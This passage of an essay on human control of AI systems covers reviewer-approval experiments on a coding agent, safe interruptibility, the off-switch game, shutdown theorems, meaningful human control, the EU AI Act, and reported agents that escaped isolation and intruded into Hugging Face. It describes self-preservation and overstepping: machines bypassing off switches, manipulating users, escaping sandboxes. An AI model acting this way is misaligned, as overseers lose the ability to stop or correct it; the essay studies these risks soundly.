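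Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and would make them more like the coasting driver. But someone who approves every step also has less reason to interrupt, because she can simply refuse, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Most interruptions also seem to have had little to do with danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing information. The next, in 17%, was that the agent was slow or doing too much. These users were mostly adjusting the work, so we can't tell from how often they interrupted whether they would notice a command that deleted their files.

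The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, much as a car alerts its driver to take over. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only if the agent asks at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not. An agent that misunderstands a task may be confident enough not to ask.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks with the agent, without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

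The decline resembles the one Mackworth found, but fatigue may not fully explain it, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. They were also working in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm anything of theirs, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in the human reviewers doing badly. But the gap between the reviewers and the check is so large that more careful reviewers would probably still have blocked fewer commands.

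The testers added very little to the automated check. They refused only 6 commands that it would have allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the check alone. Yet each tester had the power to interrupt, since refusing would have blocked the command every time, and they were under no time pressure. If control is measured by success rate, as Shepherd proposes, their control over whether such a command ran was closer to 14% than to 100%.

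### Is rare intervention a good sign?

In ordinary use, according to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, which a careful reader would also approve, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that intervention should be exceptional, and that if people have to intervene routinely, it would be better to replace or reconfigure the system.

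Some evidence supports this more favourable reading. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the staff had simply stopped paying attention, the results would probably not have improved, unless the agent had improved enough to hide their inattention. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so it may have counted some tasks as successes despite mistakes that neither it nor the staff noticed.

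The rate of refusal can't settle the matter, because it depends on three things. Let *p* be the proportion of requests that someone ought to refuse, *h* the proportion of those that she does refuse, and *f* the proportion of harmless requests that she refuses by mistake. Her overall rate of refusal is then

*r* = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The refusal rate *r* doesn't show how well a reviewer catches dangerous requests. Suppose she refuses 30 requests out of 1,000, so *r* is 3%. If 30 were dangerous and she caught them all, her oversight was perfect. If 200 were dangerous and she caught 30, she let 170 through. If she refused 30 at random, she would catch only about 3% of the dangerous ones, however many there were.

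People may rarely intervene because the process rarely goes wrong or because they aren't paying attention. To tell which, one has to measure *h*, how often people intervene when they should. The experiments with the garbage bag and the planted command both measured it. It also helps to measure *f*, how often people intervene when they shouldn't, since a person who refused everything would have a perfect *h*. The testers' refusal rate of 13.6% is well above the 3% that people refuse in ordinary use, so they were probably reading some of the requests. The 5% rate late in a session is barely above 3%.

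An organization could estimate *h* without planting dangerous requests, by having independent experts examine a random sample of the requests its staff approved and refused. If dangerous requests are very rare, though, the sample may contain none. Planting them is more efficient, but it measures only whether staff catch the kinds of danger that somebody thought to plant.

Planted tests can also change what they measure. Some airport security services project images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens of real baggage, and their staff know about it. This probably makes the staff more alert, so the results are a poor guide to how they would perform without the tests. But the tests give them a reason to expect a weapon in the next bag, and most of the drivers who hit the obstacle in Gothenburg had no such expectation.

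## Off switches for learned AI systems

The cars and coding agents in those experiments did nothing to prevent people from stopping them, but a learned AI system with a reason to stay on might. Even when a learned system doesn't resist, stopping it has less effect on it than one might expect.

### What a stop leaves unchanged

To run a learned system, a computer loads the parameters from a file and uses them to turn inputs into outputs. Thousands of copies can run from the same file at once. Stopping a copy ends its current work but doesn't change the parameters or the dispositions they produce. If a programmer halts a coding agent that is deleting the wrong files, she saves the remaining files, but another copy is just as likely to make the same mistake tomorrow.

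Someone has to adjust the system to change that tendency, because halting it leaves the tendency in place. New instructions or a filter on its outputs may work quickly, but they leave the parameters unchanged. Changing the dispositions themselves requires retraining. The makers collect examples of the mistake, train the system to respond differently, and test the result, which can take from hours to months. Retraining is also less exact than halting. The same parameters contribute to much of what the system does, so a correction can have unintended effects on other behaviour or miss some of the cases it was meant for.

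In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley describes trainers who put a system in an environment where it can block a person's way to its off switch, and who give it less reward whenever it does so. Eventually the system always lets the person through. It may have acquired a general aversion to interfering with the switch, or only an aversion to blocking people's way. In the second case it might still mislead the person, build a decoy switch or make a copy of itself that ignores the switch. The trainers can penalize every trick they think of, but a system with a long list of specific aversions would behave just as well in training as one with a general aversion. Thornley argues that nobody understands these systems well enough to tell which kind the training has produced.

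### When stopping is part of the training

Halting a system does affect its parameters if it is still learning. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Interrupting it also changes the rewards it gets.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying then earns only 0.5 on average, so the shutdowns meant to protect the robot from the rain teach it to stay indoors and avoid the more important job.

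They also give a numerical example in which each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier. One course of action gives a reward of 1 at every step but leads to a place where people can interrupt the system. Another gives 0.9 at every step and never leads there. Without interruptions, the first is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, and the second is worth 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time, the first is worth less than 1.75. A system that takes the interruptions into account will therefore choose the second and never reach the place where they happen.

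Using a stop during training can therefore produce a different system from leaving it unused. Once a system has learned to avoid interruptions, its supervisors no longer interrupt it. They may take this for good behaviour, although their own power to interrupt produced it, much as parliament's power keeps a minister from introducing a bill. This can happen without the system having any beliefs about its supervisors, as long as it received less reward where they tended to step in.

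Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the system's own policy, not as an event in its world. They call a system *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions, it learns in the long run to act as would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. One standard learning method, Q-learning, already has this property. When it estimates the value of an action, it assumes that the best available action will follow, whatever actually follows. Another, called Sarsa, uses the action that actually comes next, even if a supervisor forced it, so it learns that interruptions reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by substituting the action the system would have chosen for itself. They warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data would probably introduce another bias. The warehouse robot, for example, would then learn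 only from dry days.

The remedy requires some presses of the button to have no effect, because the system has to find out what happens when nobody interferes. Under the proofs, the probability that a press works can rise towards 1 as training goes on, but it must start lower. A supervisor who needs to stop a robot from rolling off a cliff might not accept a button that sometimes fails.

It is also uncertain how far the result extends. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible, and much of the reinforcement learning that companies now apply to language models belongs broadly to that family. The single-agent method fails with several learners because, according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), each one learns from how the others behave, and interruptions affect that behaviour.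 If passengers keep braking one self-driving car, the car behind it may learn to expect the braking, even if both cars use Q-learning.

The proofs also assume that the rewards describe the task correctly. If they do, it is good that interruptions teach the system nothing. But people often stop a system because it is doing the wrong thing, and a safely interruptible system with the wrong rewards will keep learning to do it. These people would prefer a system that treated being stopped as evidence that its goal differs from what they want.

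### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. When considering an action, the machine can act at once, bypassing the human's off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means telling the human what it proposes and waiting for her to allow the action or switch the machine off. The human knows whether the action would be good for her but cannot simply write her preferences down for the machine.

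Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the machine puts the chance that it is good at 60%. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. If the human always judges correctly, she will allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the other options, and that it is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good. Her decision gives the machine information it lacks, and waiting for that decision does not reduce the action's value.

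Real people make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the model to humans with any rate of error. Let *p* be the probability that the action is good, *g* the gain if it is good, *l* the loss if it is bad, and *e* the probability that the human decides wrongly. In the simple case where she is equally likely to err either way, deferring is worth

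*p*(1 − *e*)*g* − (1 − *p*)*el*

If she errs 30% of the time, this comes to 4.2 − 2.4, or 1.8, which is still better than acting or switching off. But suppose the machine's estimate of the chance that the action is good rises to 90%.

| What the machine does | Value if 60% likely to be good | Value if 90% likely to be good |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | −2 | 7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a human who never errs | 6 | 9 |
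| Defers to a human who errs 30% of the time | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The machine now does better by bypassing the switch. Deferring is better than acting only if the expected harm the human prevents is greater than the expected benefit she blocks, or (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)*l* > *peg*. With these gains and losses, a machine facing a human who errs 30% of the time will bypass her once its confidence exceeds about 82%. At 90% confidence it will defer only to someone who errs less than 18% of the time, and at 99% only to someone who errs less than 2%.

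In both columns, the human has the same switch, the same judgement and the same willingness to use the switch, but in the second she cannot stop the action because the machine goes ahead without her. Her capacity to interrupt the machine therefore depends partly on its dispositions. For her, a machine that goes ahead anyway is as bad as a fink that disables the switch as she reaches for it.

Unlike a driver's brakes, the human's off switch becomes less effective as the machine becomes more confident, and she most needs to stop a machine that is confident and wrong. If the machine estimates 90% when the evidence supports only 60%, it will act, which is worth −2, although deferring even to the error-prone human would have been worth 1.8.

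A defender of the machine can reply that the human is better off without the switch if the machine's estimate of 90% is sound, since the machine is maximizing her own good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. That is reasonable for a toddler, but an adult usually wants an off switch because she cannot tell whether the machine's estimates are sound, and a reply that assumes they are does not address that concern.

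Because an overconfident machine is hard to correct, designers could make a machine less confident than the evidence warrants, so that it defers more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The kind of mistakes people make also matters. The testers who reviewed a coding agent's commands for Anthropic let through 86.4% of the dangerous ones. Suppose a reviewer like them also allowed 97% of good actions. If the machine were 90% confident that its action was good, deferring to her would be worth 7.0, almost exactly the same as acting alone. It would have no reason to bypass her, because she hardly ever stops anything. At 60% confidence, deferring to her would be worth about −1.1, so a machine that knew her error rates would do better to switch itself off.

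The model's most important assumption is that the machine is trying to do what is good for the human. A learned system might have acquired some other goal, in which case her reaching for the switch would show only that it was about to be stopped. The model also assumes that the machine has no other way to learn what she wants. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a machine that had another way might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, report that even a well-meaning machine may ignore instructions that would have corrected it if it starts with mistaken assumptions about her.

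### Thornley's three theorems

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to build a system that accepts being switched off whatever its goals are. Thornley describes the *shutdown problem* as designing a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is difficult because most goals are easier to reach if the system keeps running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent for coffee, which can't fetch it if it is switched off. Conitzer wrote in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) that there is already some experimental support for the idea that AI systems may resist shutdown, though the evidence he cites comes from agents that play games.

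Thornley proves three theorems about systems that behave as if they had beliefs and preferences. The first applies when a system can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely, and loses nothing by tampering. Under the theorem's assumptions, any such system that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and any that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause it. The theorem assumes that the system thinks at least one step ahead, that it doesn't mind tampering as such, and that when it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one. It also assumes that the system's preferences are *transitive* (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that they don't depend on which other options are available, and that the system doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes it regards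 as equally good.

So the system will leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way. The second theorem shows that this will be rare. It assumes that preferences are *complete*, so for any two prospects, the system either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. Thornley imagines a system that runs for either a short or a long time and discovers from zero to five facts. For a run of a given length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the system regards a short run with three facts as equal to a long run with two, for example, it must prefer that short run to a long run with one fact, and must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it has a reason to tamper.

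Tampering usually requires giving something up, if only time. The third theorem shows that a system patient enough to be useful will sometimes make this sacrifice. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent to running for an extra day without discovering anything. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering 101 tomorrow. In other cases, a patient system might make a sacrifice to cause a shutdown. The more patient the system, the more it will sacrifice, but patience is also part of what makes it useful.

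This is also why Thornley doubts that trainers can rely on an aversion to tampering. Even if the aversion is general, it may not be strong enough. It might outweigh every incentive to tamper that the system encounters in training, but not a much larger one that it encounters later.

A learned system's behaviour may not fit any consistent set of preferences, so the theorems do not show that every useful system will resist shutdown. Thornley treats their assumptions as a list of places to look for a solution, and completeness looks the most promising. A woman who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist may still be unable to decide if the law firm offers her another £100 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, she would have chosen the law firm once it offered the extra £100. A system with similar gaps in its preferences between long and short runs could want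 more facts in a run of any length without preferring a longer or shorter run. Thornley is exploring whether training can produce such gaps.

An older proposal, *utility indifference*, compensates the system for being shut down. If carrying on would be worth 7 to it and shutting down 0, its designers add 7 whenever someone presses the button, so the system gains nothing by tampering. As Carey and Everitt explain, such a system plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It therefore has no reason to maintain equipment that only matters during a shutdown, and it may build other systems that don't shut down at all. A later version plans for both possibilities while ignoring its own influence on which one occurs. It avoids building such systems but still has no incentive to keep its users properly informed.

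### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt ask which conditions would guarantee that a person benefits from having an off switch. In their main example, a company has trained a chatbot to keep people talking. The chatbot might persuade a user not to leave, or open a new window after she closes the old one. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

- *Obedience.* The system would shut down if she asked it to. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request, S = 0 is the shutdown, and "do" means that we suppose her to make the request whether or not she actually would.
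- *Vigilance.* The system ensures that she asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting it continue would be worse for her than stopping it. She may also ask when there is no need.
- *Caution.* Shutting the system down would leave her no worse off, on average, than some neutral level.

They prove that such a system never leaves her below the neutral level on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks it to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So she does at least as well as if it had always shut down, and by the third condition that is no worse than neutral.

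These conditions resemble the requirements drawn from the example of the coasting driver. Obedience corresponds to her working brakes, and vigilance to her watching the road, though vigilance also requires that she brake when she should. Caution rules out cases like the aircraft whose engines nobody can safely switch off, as well as a system that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Obedience depends on what a system would do if asked to stop, even if nobody ever asks. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker condition, that the system never carries on after an actual request. If nobody ever makes a request, every system meets the weaker condition, including one that would ignore any request, just as the factory's button has never failed because nobody has tried it. They prefer obedience because a person's wants may change. Suppose a chatbot works out what its user really wants,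 manipulates her into asking for the opposite, and then does the opposite of what she asks, so that it shuts down exactly when it should. If she later comes to care only about being obeyed, it will leave her worse off than a shutdown would have. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is at least as good for her as shutdown, through every change in her wants that leaves her vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance.

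Vigilance is the hardest condition to meet in practice. It has to hold with probability 1, and the reviewers and drivers who stood by in experiments fell far short of that. Carey and Everitt treat it as a joint property of person and system, so a system could help by describing the consequences of its plans or by asking more often. But checking directly whether a user is vigilant requires information about what is good for her, and a system with that information would hardly need her instructions.

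The conditions also allow more manipulation than one might like. A system could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, as long as she was better off overall. Obedience requires a clear definition of shutdown, because cutting a system's power may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network and may achieve nothing if it has passed its work to other systems. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only when those other systems have stopped too.

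### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer considers a stranger approach that others had already proposed. If powerful systems resist shutdown because it keeps them from achieving their goals, designers could make shutdown the main goal. The system would do useful work only as a second choice, or in return for a promise to switch it off afterwards.

In Conitzer's design, the system runs inside two nested *sandboxes* (restricted computing environments), with the shutdown button between them. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can but keep the inner one weak enough that any system approaching a dangerous level of ability could escape it. For example, visiting a certain website might open the inner sandbox. A system that gained unrestricted access to the internet would then visit the site and press the button before doing anything else. A weaker system would be unable to reach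 the button and would do its work instead.

This is like the railway air brake, which uses the failure itself to stop the train. It doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger in time. It also doesn't meet Thornley's definition of a solution, because by his first theorem a system that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. Conitzer's own examples of how it might try include blowing up the world and creating other powerful systems to make sure the shutdown has really happened. A system might also put off its shutdown until it had finished its secondary task, perhaps because it had been trained to complete every task it was given.

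The system might also succeed too late. If people had depended on it for years before it found a way to the button, its shutdown could be a disaster. Conitzer therefore suggests that the ways out of the inner sandbox should be puzzles that a system solves either immediately or never.

He gives an informal proof that the method would keep anyone from creating a dangerous system, but the proof needs four assumptions. Every dangerous level of ability must lie above a level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger. That system must actually escape and press the button immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger systems.

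The last assumption may be the least likely to hold. Shutting down doesn't change the system's parameters, so if the developers restart it under the same conditions, it will probably shut itself down again. Retraining would take time, and the developers might first have to work out which ability had let it escape. The quickest way to get it working again would be to strengthen the inner sandbox, but if they did that every time, the system would eventually be dangerous and unable to reach the button.

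## Human override of AI in law and in organisations

Conitzer's scheme requires developers to stop building stronger systems. Whether they would do so depends on who in a company has the authority to order a stop, what those people know, and what they would lose by ordering it. Lawmakers have tried to settle some of this in advance by requiring human control or oversight, and philosophers and engineers have tried to work out what that requirement should mean.

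### Tracking and tracing

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control but did not define it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed an account based on Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, which a person has when her action comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. They treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they set two conditions for meaningful human control over it.

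*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, not just to get the right results. In one of their examples, a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and sorts new ones without a mistake. But most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow, and the program is responding to the snow, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon might hit only legitimate targets for months in the same accidental way, and nobody would have meaningful control over it.

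*Tracing* requires that at least one person among those who design, operate or deploy the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the army is responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, no one satisfies the condition. The person need not be at the controls when the harm occurs, just as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because of her earlier decision to drink.

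### Why a stop button may be neither enough nor necessary

A soldier whose whole task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on" satisfies neither condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the phrase from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The soldier affects what the weapon does, but he doesn't know what the light stands for, so his presence does not make the weapon respond to any reason he has. Someone with better information may still react too late, like the drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it, or may have a button that stops only one part of a system while the part that matters keeps running.

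The account also allows a person to control a process without being able to interrupt it. Roorda, a writer on military law, argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can have enough control over a weapon even if nobody supervises it during the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller need not be close to the event in space or time, though they doubt that commanders today understand such weapons well enough. Their civilian example is a town that gives self-driving cars separate lanes because the cars can't deal safely with cyclists. The planners' reasons then determine what the cars do, and nobody has to sit ready to brake.

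Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, apply the idea of meaningful human control to city streets. They want to keep people in control while giving drivers as little to do as possible, partly because a driver can nominally have control that she lacks the mental capacity to exercise. They also point out that control can pass to the wrong people. If designers let cars exceed the speed limit because human drivers do, they have in effect replaced the legislators, even if every passenger is content.

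The tracking account and the capacity view both depend on what would happen if things were different, but the capacity view concerns what the person could do, while tracking concerns what the system would do. A stop button can still contribute to tracking. Suppose children arrive at a target after a weapon has been launched. If the weapon would recognize them and turn away, it tracks the commander's reasons without a stop. If it wouldn't, calling it off may be the only way for those reasons to have any effect. So many existing systems probably need a usable stop in practice, even though the definition of tracking doesn't mention one.

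### Objections to the account

On this account, a system that nobody can stop is under meaningful human control if it tracks all the relevant human reasons and its makers understand it well. Many people would say instead that such a system serves us well and that we are lucky, and a republican would compare it to the kindly master. A defender of the account can answer that the master might change his mind, whereas this system would, by hypothesis, respond if we came to have good reason to want something else. That seems a fair answer, but it assumes we know that the system tracks our reasons, and people want to be able to stop a system largely because they might be wrong about that.

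It is also unclear whose reasons count. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon tracks her reasons, bad as they are, so she controls it and is to blame. But they defined tracking in terms of *moral* reasons. Veluwenkamp tries to resolve an ambiguity in the framework in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022). *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) cites that paper for a distinction between reasons that really favour an action and reasons that motivate someone to take it. The commander's weapon responds only to the second kind.

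Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons may not favour any one option. Suppose a company uses a program to choose between two job applicants whose strengths are so different that neither is better overall. The two careers of Thornley's undecided woman are similar. A program that picks one applicant is not responding to a reason that favours her over the other, and the manager who signs off can't justify the choice by the balance of reasons. Kozlovski thinks such cases are a problem for both tracking and tracing. They may also be a reason for the manager to make the choice himself, even if the program weighs reasons as well as he does.

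According to Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, critics have also called the concept ill-defined and too abstract to guide designers. They try to make it practical, and one of their proposals concerns how organisations distribute work:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. The operator of the Uber car in Tempe had responsibility and authority, but the design of her job made it hard for her to stay attentive. A manager who has the authority to reject a program's hiring recommendations, but signs them all without assessing the candidates, is in a similar position. Giving someone authority costs an organisation much less than giving her the time and knowledge to use it.

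### When control over AI is good

In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) treats the power to stop something as only one part of control. How much control a person has also depends on whether the thing follows her wishes, how well she understands it, whether she can monitor it, and how precisely she can steer it. Her control is more *robust* if she keeps it in a wider range of circumstances, which is close to Shepherd's measure. With AI systems, different people often hold these parts of control. A developer may understand the system, an operator may watch it, and a director may be the only one allowed to switch it off. Each of them may have little control unless they talk to each other.

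More control is not always better. Nyholm takes an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys every spoken order, so a passenger who says "stop" on a motorway may cause a crash. Nyholm also thinks the value of control depends on what is controlled. He considers self-control good, perhaps in itself, and if an organisation acts through its AI systems, keeping them under control is a kind of self-control and losing control of them is a kind of failure of self-control. He considers controlling another adult bad in itself. He doubts that robots will ever be persons, but thinks complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like one would symbolise something wrong. Since losing control of such a robot might also be dangerous, he advises against building one without a very good reason.

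The argument from symbolism seems weaker for a power that nobody uses. A switch on a robot's back expresses little until someone reaches for it to end an argument. If the robot were a person, though, even an unused switch would matter a great deal, because on Pettit's view its owner would dominate it however kind he was. Nyholm's worry gives little reason to give up the ability to stop systems that are not persons, and he accepts that control over AI systems that are mere tools is usually good.

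### Definitions of oversight, control and loss of control

Laws and company policies often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They define *control* as operational action that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. *Oversight* takes place afterwards or belongs to management and policy, and includes audits, appeals and liability for harm. An alarm that detects unusual behaviour is a form of oversight, but it prevents harm only if the person it alerts has a means of control.

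Manheim and Homewood quote a definition of control from the literature on company boards: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". This is close to the capacity view. But they also emphasize that some processes are too fast for anyone to use such a capacity. Engineers control a fuel injector, for example, by fixing its limits beforehand. To do that, they have to know the situations in which it will operate, which is rarely possible for a general-purpose AI system.

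Manheim and Homewood's distinction between oversight and control is not always sharp. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of a production line oversees the system if the system is only the production line, but if it also includes her, she is part of how the factory controls what it sells. Manheim and Homewood accept that managers partly decide where to draw the system's boundary, and ask only that managers explain how the supervision works.

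Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set plausible goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Their definition does not mention power over anything in particular. If the coasting driver's hill is straight and empty, her safe arrival may be a foregone conclusion, in which case, oddly, she cannot be in control of it, however alert she is. She could still be in control of a different goal, which is to arrive safely whatever appears on the road.

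Most definitions of *loss of control* in the AI literature concern people's failure to constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues think people can also lose control when an AI system disrupts what they were doing without gaining any control itself. Suppose a company can switch off the program that runs its payroll but has no other way to pay its staff. It controls the program in the usual sense, but it can't reliably achieve both its goals of stopping a faulty program and paying people on Friday. Conversely, people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system, much as they now do without controlling the weather.

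In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish *technical control*, which exists if someone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system, from *institutional control*, which requires identifiable people who have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that a system should stop, and who are accountable if they fail to act. They call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They want every AI developer to state publicly who can stop a system, since when, and with what measurable results, and whether anyone has used the stop or tested it in front of independent observers.

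The point about the factory's emergency button also applies to people. An engineer may have written permission to halt a training run costing millions, but nobody knows whether her managers would back her until she does it. A drill would test some of this, but not whether they would back her when the loss was real. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, before any stop was needed. This is a better measure than the number of stops, but a company could raise it by recording trivial changes, and a low number would be as ambiguous as a low rate of refusals.

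### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to

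- understand its capacities and limits and monitor its operation,
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

So the Act requires a standing power to interrupt and much of what makes that power usable. The words "in a safe state" allow for systems that, like aircraft, can't safely stop at any moment. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed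 it. Because this rule requires approval rather than just allowing interruption, inaction blocks the decision instead of letting it through.

But Article 14 mainly concerns what overseers are *able* to do. It sets no minimum for how often they must catch an error or how quickly the system must stop. The testers who let through most of a coding agent's dangerous commands had everything they needed to refuse them. Overseers can also be aware of a tendency to over-rely on a system and still fail to resist it. According to Manheim and Homewood, the Act leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight. They cite the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell".

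These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices.

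The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market. So even without the delay, Article 14 would probably not have applied to the most serious failure of human control reported in the summer of 2026.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several of its models, with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI confirmed this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

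CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion to more than two months before the attack. In September, the UN-mandated Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the brief, engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

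The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found this out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

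OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any time, since they were its own evaluations, but it did not know that it needed to. Hugging Face noticed the attack but could only shut the agents out of its systems. When OpenAI stopped the runs on 20 July, the attack had been over for a week, so however quickly the stop took effect, it was too late to protect Hugging Face.

An earlier intervention by OpenAI also interrupted the agents' behaviour without changing the tendency that produced it. According to the summary of the panel's brief, OpenAI rebuilt a service that the agents had been misusing and deleted the message board they had set up, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

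OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement after the event. If it is right, OpenAI had the means to notice the danger but was not using them where it arose. Tracing may also have failed, because the engineers who saw the traffic in May did not understand what the agents could do.

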